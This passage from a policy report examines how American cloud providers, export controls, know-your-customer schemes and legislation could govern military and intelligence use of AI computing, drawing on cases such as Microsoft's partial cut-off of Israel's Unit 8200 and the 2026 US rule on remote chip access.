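The comparison with Khan is imperfect because he used an online service, where an administrator can close a single account in moments. Nobody in California could do that to an isolated system in a German military data centre.

### What a sovereign cloud leaves in American hands

A sovereign cloud is a service designed to give foreign companies or governments little or no control over it. The term covers very different products. In a statement to the German parliament's lobbying register, Google distinguished between control over data, software and daily operations, and said it did not claim to offer "the" sovereign solution.

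The table compares how three American measures would affect three kinds of cloud. The entries are inferences from how the systems work, and courts have not tested most of them.

| Measure | Ordinary region in Europe | Air-gapped, run by the provider's staff | Air-gapped, run by the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal order for data | Provider hands over what it can reach, though the customer's own keys may keep the content unreadable | Open to dispute, because staff may be able to reach some data on the customer's premises | Provider has nothing to hand over |
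| Order to stop serving the customer | Provider can cut off the service at once | Staff stop work, and the customer has to run the system itself | System keeps running |
| Ban on updates, parts and new AI models | Customer has already lost the service | System gradually becomes outdated | System gradually becomes outdated |

A customer that runs its own air-gapped cloud removes the danger of a sudden loss of service and most of the danger of a secret demand for its data. It still depends on American software and usually on American chips. Germany could probably operate its Google clouds for months or years after a break with Washington, but it could not expect Google to supply a new AI model or fix a serious fault.

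Replacing the supplier would also be harder than in a dispute with one company. If Google refused to serve an ally for its own reasons, the ally could turn to AWS or Microsoft, but US sanctions or an export ban could stop all three at once. Contracts with several American providers therefore give an ally good protection against a refusal by any one company but almost none against action by the US government. The CMA put the 2024 market shares for rented computing infrastructure in Britain and the European Economic Area at 30–40% each for Microsoft and AWS and 5–10% for Google. Together the three have 65–90% of the market, and the remaining suppliers offer a narrower range of services.

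The US government would harm its own interests by using this power against an ally. Britain intends its Google system partly for sharing intelligence with the United States, according to SC Media's *UK MoD strikes £400M cloud deal with Google*, so a cut-off could deprive American agencies of information too. A cut-off would also give every other ally a strong reason to leave American cloud providers. Washington is not known to have ordered a provider to cut off an allied military, and the sanctions on the ICC are only weak evidence that it would.

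For allied militaries, the US government is a more important gatekeeper than the provider. A provider that refuses service on its own initiative risks its contracts and reputation, and the customer can prepare by keeping a second supplier. But if the US government orders an American provider to cut off service, the provider has little choice, because disobeying would be a crime in the United States. The threat of a cutoff is therefore credible even when the provider would lose money and has no objection to what the customer is doing.

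## Cloud providers as enforcers of AI rules

Sanctions let the US government use a cloud provider against one named customer. Some researchers also want governments to give providers permanent duties to help enforce general rules on AI. Other industries already have similar duties. Airlines must check who their passengers are and refuse to carry some of them, and banks must keep customer records and report suspicious payments.

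Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that cloud computing suits this approach. The most advanced AI models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide and easy to count. Few companies can rent out that many, and each may serve several AI developers, so a regulator could learn much about the industry from a few providers.

### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues proposed that providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

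| Role | What goes in | What the provider does | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | The customer's model, code and data | Guards the buildings, machines and networks | Protection against theft and sabotage | Skilled state hackers may still get in, and the customer's own mistakes can let others in |
| Record keeper | Identity documents, billing data, hours of chip use | Stores them in a consistent form | Statistics for policymakers and evidence after an incident | Customers can give false identities or spread work among providers |
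| Verifier | The customer's description of its job and the provider's own measurements | Checks one against the other | Confirmation, or a report to the regulator | Customers can disguise jobs, and the provider cannot normally check their data or code |
| Enforcer | A violation that the provider or the government has found | Slows, suspends or refuses the job | The job stops at that provider | The provider may lack legal authority, and the customer may have other machines |

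Suppose a law required developers to notify the government before training a model above a certain size. A developer rents 30,000 chips and tells its cloud provider that it will train a dozen small models, none of them large enough to report. The provider records the developer's identity and the hours it uses, then checks whether the machines exchange data in a dozen separate groups or work together as one cluster. If they work as one cluster for weeks, the provider asks for an explanation. If the explanation is unconvincing, the provider alerts the regulator and cuts the developer's capacity until the developer files the notice.

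Customers are willing to pay for security, as the Pentagon already does in its classified regions. Record keeping costs little extra because providers need most of the same data for billing. But verification and enforcement can bring a provider into conflict with its customers. To limit the intrusion, Heim and colleagues suggested spot checks for less risky work and reports to the government only when a provider had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

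A provider may also be reluctant to report a customer whose success it profits from. When Heim and colleagues wrote, Microsoft had close financial ties to OpenAI, and Amazon to Anthropic, while Google trained its own models in its own data centres. Heim and colleagues therefore wanted governments to inspect the providers too, protect whistleblowers and perhaps license companies that rent out computing on this scale.

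### Knowing the customer

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) develops part of this plan in more detail. The scheme is based on the know-your-customer (KYC) rules for banks, which require a bank to verify who its customers are and to keep or report records about them.

The scheme starts with a threshold for the total number of operations that a customer's rented chips perform, which providers can estimate from billing records. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which would have affected only a few customers at the time.

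A customer approaching the threshold would give the provider its incorporation papers and name its directors and anyone who controlled the company or owned at least a quarter of it. It would also explain in general terms how it planned to use the computing. The provider would check these details against official registers and investigate anyone to whom the customer sublet machines. It would watch for use that did not match the stated purpose and report customers who fitted a high-risk profile set by the government. Warning signs might include funding from an unclear source or large flows of data to a country of concern.

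Banks' experience suggests that such a scheme needs penalties from the start. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers broke theirs into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. Compliance cost American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim expected a cloud scheme to cost much less because it would cover far fewer companies.

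A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would help most against a foreign military that rented computing through a front company. It would help much less with a customer like Israel's defence ministry, whose identity Microsoft knew all along.

### American rules since 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 gave providers some of these duties. It required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' existence and location. It also directed the Commerce Department to make providers report foreign customers who used their services for training on that scale.

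The reporting threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. A developer could therefore have trained a reportable model on a cluster below that threshold by running it for longer.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the order's provisions on foreign customers. It would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however little the customer rented. Heim and colleagues noted criticism that such broad checks would do little against hackers, would invade privacy and would make American providers less competitive. The rule would also have let the government order a provider to restrict a foreign customer or a whole country, but only after a pattern of malicious hacking. It would not have given the government explicit power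 to stop a foreign customer from training a dangerous model.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, ending its reporting requirements. The proposed identity checks were also based on an order against foreign hackers that Trump had signed in January 2021, which remained in place. The Commerce Department could therefore still finish that part of the rule, but it does not appear to have done so.

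Just before leaving office, the Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled exports of the weights of some AI models. American companies and allied governments objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

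None of these measures closed a much older gap in export controls. The government said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through a cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that needed a licence to import an advanced American chip could still rent the same kind of chip in another country.

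Washington began to address remote access through its chip export rules in 2026. In January it agreed to consider some exports to China, including Nvidia's H200 chips, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), applicants needed know-your-customer (KYC) and remote-access safeguards to qualify. In May the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs export controls, reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China.

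### What the November 2026 rule requires

On 19 November 2026 the US government extended its chip controls to companies that rent out computing abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the aim is to stop customers from using foreign data centres to get around limits on chip exports. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which the bureau enforces.

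Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second therefore has a TPP of 16,000, and the threshold equals the combined TPP of 750 such chips.

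The rule makes several demands on the company that runs the data centre:

- It must investigate its customers, including their direct and indirect owners.
- It must add up the computing it provides across linked data centres, meaning sites that share work and data as a single system.
- It must get a licence if it later starts providing computing above the threshold to these companies, even if it acquired the chips legally for another purpose.
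- If it was already providing that much before the rule appeared, it has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that they will be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

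Suppose a Malaysian company buys 2,000 of the chips described above and rents 500 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm. The chip supplier needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia. The rental amounts to 8 million TPP, which is below the threshold. A year later the subsidiary asks for 1,000 chips, or 16 million TPP, so the Malaysian company must get a licence before it agrees. An American hyperscaler with a data centre nearby could have imported its chips under the exemption, but it would still need a licence for the larger rental.

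The rule makes providers record keepers and, to some extent, enforcers, because they must refuse large rentals to these customers unless they have a licence. It is less drastic than the blanket ban on Chinese access to cloud computing that Egan and Heim advised against, because it has a threshold and officials will consider applications case by case. But if officials rarely approve applications, the effect on large customers will be much the same as that of a ban.

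For most customers, the provider needs to know who they are and how much they rent, but not what they are computing. But the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts, and to apply that exemption a provider has to know what kind of job the customer is running. It could ask the customer for a declaration and perhaps check it with workload classification, but it would have trouble ruling out that some of the chips were doing other work.

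The rule also seems to leave out computing inside the United States. It applies to exports and to later transfers abroad, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the rule's target as overseas data centres. A Chinese company that rented chips in Virginia would therefore probably not be covered.

### A training run and an archive of phone calls

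Both the 2023 order and the 2026 rule rely on size thresholds, which work much better for training a large model than for many of the jobs a military or intelligence agency might run.

Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and reaches 40% of that speed in practice, completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. The run therefore needs about 29,000 chips. (Heim and colleagues estimated 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, apparently because they expected each chip to get through less work.)

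People in Unit 8200 described their goal as a "million calls an hour." If each call lasts three minutes, that is 50,000 hours of audio every hour. 500 chips could keep up if each transcribed at 100 times real speed. Running all year at 40% use, they would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

| | Training run | Transcribing a million calls an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed | 29,000 for 100 days | 500, running continuously |
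| Operations | 10²⁶ in total | 6 × 10²⁴ a year |
| 2023 order: report training above 10²⁶ operations | At the threshold | Not covered, because it is not training |
| 2026 rule: licence above 12 million TPP, if a Chinese company rents the chips | 464 million TPP, about 39 times the threshold | 8 million TPP, two-thirds of the threshold |

Even if the 2023 order had counted transcription, the unit would have needed about 16 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The 2026 rule has a much lower threshold, but the job would still fall below it.

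The unit might also need far fewer than 500 chips. The *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), which compares speech recognition models, measured OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 at 146 times real-time speed on short English recordings. At that rate, the unit would need about 340 chips. Nvidia's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 ran at 3,330 times real-time speed, which would cut the number to about 15. That version of Parakeet handles only European languages, but an Arabic model of similar speed could transcribe all the calls on two ordinary AI servers.

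A government could lower the threshold to 15 chips, but it would then collect reports on many ordinary businesses, such as call centres, whose records would look much like the intelligence unit's. Egan and Heim accepted this limitation. They noted that some dangerous AI models need little computing and thought governments should deal with them in other ways. The harm from a surveillance archive depends on whose calls it contains and what happens to those people, and has little to do with the number of computing operations.

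### Ways around the rules

A customer could split a large job among several providers so that none of them sees enough to report it. Heim and colleagues replied that this becomes impractical if the reporting threshold is slightly above the size of current models. The next generation usually needs about ten times as much computing, so a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough spare chips and coordinate the training across all of them. Providers could also track how fast a customer uses computing, which would help expose a developer that trained its model in stages at different companies.

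Their reply holds only if advanced models continue to need enormous amounts of computing. To catch a job split among several providers, those providers would also have to compare records, and Egan and Heim warned that American competition law might restrict this. They wanted the government to publish guidance on what rival companies could share.

Transcription is much easier to split because each phone call is a separate job. An intelligence unit could send a tenth of its recordings to each of ten providers and lose almost no speed. The same method could get around the 2026 rule. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of five unrelated data centres and stay below the threshold at every one. If it connected the sites to train a single model, they might count as linked data centres, but it could transcribe recordings at each site without connecting them.

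Some customers will object that their provider is informing on them to a government. Heim and colleagues answered that the duties would cover only a few companies with very large computing jobs and would rely mostly on data that providers already hold. That should reassure an American AI developer, which would have to disclose some of the same facts to a regulator anyway.

Foreign customers have more reason to worry. As Heim and colleagues acknowledged, the US government has used intelligence law to demand access to tens of thousands of Microsoft accounts, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services. A foreign defence ministry would be especially wary, because a sudden rise in its computing use could suggest that it was preparing an operation. For close allies, Heim and colleagues suggested that providers report to the customer's own government, which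 could share some information with Washington.

Customers could also move to a country with fewer rules. American hyperscalers dominate many markets, but China has its own, including Alibaba and Tencent. Britain, India and Japan have explored building more computing capacity under national control. The American companies have data centres around the world, so a single rental can fall under the laws of the provider's home country, the customer's country and the country where the machines are.

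To discourage such moves, Heim and colleagues considered a "club" of countries that would sell advanced chips only to places with similar oversight. The 2026 rule applies some of the same pressure. The US government says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter controls on chips. This is closer to a threat than a club, because the other countries did not help write the rules. It will work only as long as American chips are much better than the alternatives.

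Smaller providers may suffer even if they follow the rules, because they cannot spread the cost of lawyers and ownership checks over a business as large as a hyperscaler's. The exemption for American companies adds to the hyperscalers' advantage in the five countries with a high risk of diversion. A KYC scheme with a high threshold would be easier on small providers, since most of them could not host a job large enough to reach it.

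Chips that a customer owns are the hardest to control. Heim and colleagues wanted companies that train AI in their own data centres to follow the same rules as companies that rent computing power, with chip registries and inspections to catch violations. A government could impose these rules on a domestic company but could hardly impose them on a foreign intelligence agency. If each chip cost $30,000, 500 chips would cost $15 million, which a wealthy state could easily afford.

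Egan and Heim pointed out that a government cannot recall an exported chip, whereas a provider can cut off access to a rented one at any time. Washington therefore has some reason to prefer that foreign customers rent. If it makes renting too difficult, those customers will have a stronger incentive to smuggle American chips or buy Chinese ones, and no American provider will have records of how they use them.

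### Military exemptions

Many AI laws exclude military uses. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers private contractors as well as armed forces. European treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act's preamble describes international law as a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

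The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sells the same transcription service to call centres and to a European intelligence agency, it must still follow any parts of the Act that apply to the commercial product. The agency's use of the service for national security falls outside the Act. If the agency later lent the system to the police for an ordinary criminal investigation, the Act would apply to that use.

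Repealing the exemption would not make cloud providers enforcers of the AI Act. The Act mainly regulates companies that develop or supply AI and organisations that use it. It presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model, not the company that rented out the chips, has to notify the European Commission. A cloud provider has no general duty under the Act to identify its customers or stop them from violating its rules.

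Other governments have made similar exceptions. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes national defence and does not require countries to apply it to their national security work. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, excludes AI used solely for defence or national security. The White House's 2025 guidance on federal agencies' use of AI excludes AI in national security systems.

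Governments defend these exemptions partly by arguing that a public register of military AI could help an enemy find weaknesses. Armed forces also have their own lawyers and must follow the laws of war. But the exemptions remove independent checks from some of the uses that can do the most harm, such as mass surveillance and the selection of targets. The need for secrecy is a good reason to keep details from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep them from an inspector with a security clearance.

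Laws on cloud hosts may sometimes apply where laws on their military users do not. For instance, the Irish regulator assessing the complaint about Unit 8200's archive has no authority over Israel's intelligence service, but it can fine Microsoft if the company broke European privacy law.

### What cloud rules could still do about military AI

Export controls can make it harder for a rival's military to train or run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the 2026 rule partly on the grounds that advanced AI could help foreign forces develop weapons or coordinate cyberattacks. The rule does not require the government to show that a customer has military ties, so it also restricts Chinese companies with purely civilian plans. But a front company for the Chinese military could rent 400 chips at one data centre without exceeding the threshold.

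Governments could close that gap by combining the size threshold with a list of banned customers. Sanctions already use such lists. KYC checks on ownership would help providers recognise a listed organisation behind an unfamiliar name, though a determined intelligence service could probably create companies faster than investigators could identify them.

The US government is much less likely to use these rules against an ally. The 2026 rule would not affect Unit 8200, because Israel is not under an American arms embargo. The government could attach conditions, such as a ban on mass surveillance, to the computing it lets allied militaries rent. But it would have to want such a ban, and it has been asking its own AI suppliers to accept any lawful use.

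When the customer is a government's own military, records may be the most useful thing a cloud provider can supply. Even where AI laws exempt the military, a legislature could require every military cloud contract to include regular reports to a security-cleared inspector. The reports might list how many AI chip-hours each military office used, which models it ran, how many requests it sent and how much audio or video it processed.

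Suppose a cloud provider's report showed an inspector that one intelligence office was transcribing 50,000 hours of audio every hour. That is far too much to come from a small number of suspects, so the inspector could demand the legal authorisation and examine a sample of the recordings. The report alone would not show whose calls they were or whether the interception was lawful, but the provider could prompt an investigation without reading any of the content or judging the operation.

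This arrangement avoids several problems providers face when they try to enforce their own policies. The inspector can see classified facts that a company's executives cannot, and has legal authority to demand answers. The provider also runs less risk of retaliation, because its competitors all have the same duty.

The law would have to clearly authorise the reports, because the Pentagon's standard cloud clause probably restricts what providers may do with such detailed records. An inspector would also need reports from every provider and reseller, because a job split among several companies could look small in any one company's records.

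The inspector would also need independence and technical staff. If the official who receives the reports answers to the commander who ordered the surveillance, the reports may change nothing. A legislature that reviews them only once a year may learn about a programme long after the military has acted on its results.

The method works best in commercial and classified regions that the provider runs. In an air-gapped system that the military runs itself, the military would have to keep the records, and the inspector would need to check them against something the military could not easily alter, such as the number of chips delivered or the building's electricity use.

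## Whether companies should decide which military uses to host

Few laws specify which military work a cloud provider may host, so the company often decides, at least where its contract allows it to. People who study surveillance and military AI disagree about whether companies should make that decision.

### The case for a company check

In *Surveillance Intermediaries*, Rozenshtein (2018) argued that governments depend on companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook to carry out surveillance, and that these companies often limit it. They may insist on formal legal orders and challenge them in court, design products that are harder to monitor, or rally lawmakers and the public. In 2016, for example, Apple fought a court order to help the FBI unlock the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers.

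He did not think this resistance was always good. Companies strengthen democratic control when they bring Congress, the courts and the public into a decision that an intelligence agency would otherwise have made alone, but weaken it when they change their technology in ways that prevent lawful surveillance. Microsoft's decision to cut off Unit 8200 did some of both, since the company announced it publicly but made it alone.

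Berger extended the theory to hosting. Microsoft supplied the storage and software for the surveillance itself, whereas Apple had only made a phone that the FBI wanted to open. Berger thought a company's refusal matters most when other checks are weak. An intelligence unit blamed for missing an attack, as Unit 8200 was after October 2023, has a strong incentive to collect more data. Other government agencies are unlikely to overrule it, and courts in many democracies defer to the executive on national security.

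A cloud host is a fairly weak check on military uses, however, because the customer can usually go elsewhere. Even Apple's refusal to unlock an iPhone didn't stop the FBI, which paid an outside firm to open it.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, give companies a different reason to refuse. The Principles are not binding law, but many large companies, including Microsoft, say they follow them. Under the Principles, a company should respect human rights even if the government it serves does not, and should keep checking whether its business is linked to abuses.

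How a company should respond depends on its part in the harm. If it causes or contributes to an abuse, it should stop. If it is linked to the abuse only because a customer used its product, it should use whatever leverage it has over the customer, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. A host that rents out ordinary storage probably has only this looser link to what a military does with it. A host whose engineers build a special system for an intelligence unit is closer to contributing. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) cites an allegation in The Guardian that Microsoft gave Israeli intelligence units about 19,000 hours of engineering support, worth $10 million, during the war.

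Under the Principles, a company may have good reason to end a business relationship even if another provider will take over the work. Microsoft appears to lack leverage over Israel's defence ministry, so under the Principles it has reason to consider leaving, although doing so might not help any Palestinians.

### Objections and replies

Rozenshtein also argues against company control on democratic grounds. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), he wrote that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 fighter and then decide which missions it could fly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Anthropic's limits on military use "undemocratic". According to Lawfare, he said the Pentagon would not let a company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed".

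One reply, which Rozenshtein accepts, is that a company that declines to sell something does not control the military, which can buy from somebody else. But a refusal becomes more like a veto when the host is harder to replace. The reply is therefore less convincing when a host withdraws in the middle of a contract and the customer would need three years to move, as DISA estimated for some US Navy systems.

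Another reply is that voters and legislators cannot supervise military uses they do not know about. Michael's argument depends on Congress having considered these uses, but Rozenshtein points out that Congress has set no substantive rules on which AI applications the military may pursue. Deeks (2020) argued in *Secrecy Surrogates* that technology companies can help check the government when secrecy keeps the public from doing so. A host's staff may be among the few outsiders who know that a programme exists.

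Weak oversight is a good reason to want another check, but it doesn't make executives a reliable one. Rozenshtein asks readers to imagine a later president whose AI supplier refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Someone who welcomed Microsoft's decision might be appalled if a cloud provider whose owner disliked immigration cut off a refugee agency for that reason.

The democratic objection is also weaker when the people affected have no vote. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote in Israel's national elections, so they had no say over the unit that recorded their calls. Microsoft also did not override American voters by refusing part of a foreign ministry's business. Israelis can still object to a foreign company limiting their defence, and Berger suggested that American lawmakers consider whether the US government should have a say in such decisions.

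Another objection is that companies know too little to judge military operations, since their executives rarely see the classified facts. A company can reduce this problem by applying a narrow rule it published in advance, then giving the customer a chance to answer, as Microsoft did.

Even a narrow rule leaves open which products it should cover. Berger asked whether a company that objects to a surveillance programme itself, and not just to its use of the cloud, should also worry about Word, Excel and Windows. The Guiding Principles suggest looking at how much a product contributes to the abuse. The word processor in which an officer writes a report contributes very little compared with storage that holds millions of intercepted calls.

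Finally, a sudden cut-off could kill people if it disabled a system that warns of missile attacks or coordinates medical evacuations. The Guiding Principles tell companies to consider the harm of leaving, and Berger urged them to be extraordinarily cautious about cutting off security agencies. A host can give notice, keep defensive services running and help the customer move. But these steps reduce its leverage, so a host that refuses to endanger lives may have to accept that the disputed work will continue elsewhere.

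### Leaving the limits to legislatures

Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules. If one company refuses a use, the government can find another supplier, whereas a law applies to every supplier and remains in force under the next president. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research institute, also urged Congress to act. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposed that the executive branch get congressional approval before using advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse.

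Under such laws, a cloud provider would enforce limits that elected representatives had set. It might refuse a prohibited job or keep records for an inspector, but it would not need its own view on whether a war was just.

Congress made some progress in 2026. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes several Senate bills and the parts of the annual defence policy bill that drew on them. The Senate version would ban the military from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, conducting certain domestic surveillance, or using autonomous weapons to kill without appropriate human judgement. An earlier bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin would have let the defence secretary waive the ban on autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances, but the Senate version allows no waiver. The less prescriptive House version would create a programme for reporting AI incidents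 and require the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed its version of the bill by mid-October, but only a committee had approved the Senate's. The two chambers still have to agree on a final text, and none appears to have become law by early December.

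The Senate's bans would give a host clear grounds to object to certain surveillance of people in the United States. But Just Security notes that most AI used to develop targets would remain outside the bans. They also would not prohibit an American host from transcribing millions of foreigners' calls if asked to, and they would not apply to Israel's military at all. If legislators protect mainly their own citizens, companies will still have to decide whether to host work like Unit 8200's.

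### What has moved companies in practice

Employees have led the best-known campaigns against military contracts. The table compares three of them.

| Campaign | Aim | What it won | What it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff against Project Maven (2018) | Stop Google supplying AI to analyse drone video | Google let its contract expire and published a list of AI uses it would not pursue | The Pentagon continued with other companies, and Google removed the list in 2025 |
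| No Tech for Apartheid (from 2021) | End Google and Amazon's Nimbus contract with Israel | Publicity | The contract continues, and Google fired about 50 workers after sit-ins in 2024 |
| No Azure for Apartheid (from 2024) | End Microsoft's business with Israel's military | A first review, then a partial cut-off after The Guardian's investigation | Most of the business continues, and Microsoft fired several protesters |

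About 4,000 Google employees signed the petition against Maven, and around a dozen resigned. Google met their demands within months, probably in part because it could decline to renew its contract, but Maven continued. According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, which Just Security cites, the military used the Maven Smart System in the 2019 raid that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group. In June 2026, a Pentagon official said in a court filing that a government version of Grok had helped Maven's users deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran.

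Israeli officials reportedly designed the Nimbus contract to withstand pressure from employees. Google and Amazon would have to breach it to meet the demands of the campaign against Nimbus, whereas Google could leave Maven by letting its contract expire.

No Azure for Apartheid set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters in August 2025, shortly after The Guardian's investigation. A year later, the group's organisers said Microsoft still needed to cut its ties with the Israeli military (KIRO 7, *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026).

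IHRB concluded that Microsoft acted because of outside journalism and the legal review that followed, not because of internal criticism. This probably gives the staff too little credit, because The Guardian and its partners relied partly on leaked company documents and interviews with Microsoft employees. Workers seem to have had more effect by supplying evidence than by protesting, though the protests may have encouraged some of them to speak.

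Investors have pushed in the same direction without winning a vote. In 2022, two proposals for independent reviews of Microsoft's sales to the US military got 20% and 11% of shareholders' votes, GeekWire reported. In December 2025, a proposal on how well Microsoft checks for human rights abuses by customers got over 26%. It returned for a vote on 8 December 2026, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The investors who filed it held more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, up from $80 million the year before. That is a tiny part of a company worth trillions.

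The 2026 proposal stresses that The Guardian discovered the misuse, not Microsoft's own checks (IPJC, 2026). Other investors see such proposals as political. JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, welcomed the defeat of the 2025 proposal and described it as aligned with the movement to boycott Israel. More than 70% of the votes opposed the proposal, according to ADL (2025). Even a defeated proposal forces the board to answer in public, but the board can still keep the contract.

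### Complicity and European privacy law

A company may be complicit in an abuse if it helps someone else commit it. International criminal tribunals have generally required that the help had a substantial effect on the crime and that the helper knew it would assist. The International Criminal Court's statute is stricter, requiring the helper to have acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime. That court tries only individuals, so it could prosecute an executive but not a company.

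*AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) cites Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, who accused Microsoft, Amazon and Google of complicity in an "economy of genocide" by supplying cloud services to Israel's military. Israel denies committing genocide. To win a case, an accuser would have to link a company's services to particular crimes, which is difficult when even the company does not know what it is hosting.

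Legal groups have tried to make it harder for companies to plead ignorance. On 7 December 2026 a coalition sent Microsoft and its executives a second warning that the company's products were probably contributing substantially to violations of international law, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026). A company that has received such a letter will find it harder to claim later that it didn't know. But this also gives a host an incentive not to investigate its customers thoroughly, because what it learns may make it liable if it keeps serving them.

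American courts have become much less of a threat to providers. In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), members of the Falun Gong religious movement alleged that Cisco had built surveillance technology that helped China find and arrest them. They sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that foreigners have used to bring human rights claims, and one of them also sued two executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act. On 23 June the Supreme Court ruled that courts may not create new claims for violations of international law under the Alien Tort Statute, and that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover people who only aid torture. A Palestinian who sued a cloud provider for assisting Israeli abuses would therefore almost certainly lose under either law. The ruling does not protect providers from foreign courts or from claims under other laws.

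European privacy law may be a more practical risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data for the controller. A defence ministry that stores recordings of phone calls would be the controller, and its cloud provider would normally be the processor. The regulation covers a processor's European operations even if the people in the recordings live elsewhere. A processor must follow the controller's documented instructions, keep the data secure, and tell the controller if it thinks an instruction breaks the law.

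A host could argue that the GDPR excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security. A regulator or court would have to decide whether that exclusion protects a private company working for a foreign intelligence service. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide revenue for breaches of the GDPR's basic principles and its rules on sending data abroad. It is 2% for breaches of many of a processor's own duties, or about $5.6 billion on Microsoft's 2025 revenue.

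According to IHRB, Microsoft was alarmed because having the servers in Europe exposed it to regulators. So privacy law can push a cloud provider to act when its own policies have not. But a military can avoid this by moving its recordings out of Europe.

### When a data centre becomes a military target

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was later damaged, possibly by a drone that hit something nearby. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls this the first documented deliberate attack on commercial data centres of this kind in a military operation.

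Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting, according to The Intercept (2026). Customers lost access to banking, payment and delivery services, and the Emirati sites were still not working normally ten days later. Iranian state television said the attack concerned the centres' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. There is no public evidence that any military was using the centres.

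Moffet and Travers wrote that US and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* reported that on 31 March Iranian state media threatened American companies including Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

Klonowska and Schmitt explain in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* that a data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying or disabling it would give the attacker a definite military advantage. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon isn't enough, because the particular building must be serving the military or be about to do so. An attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

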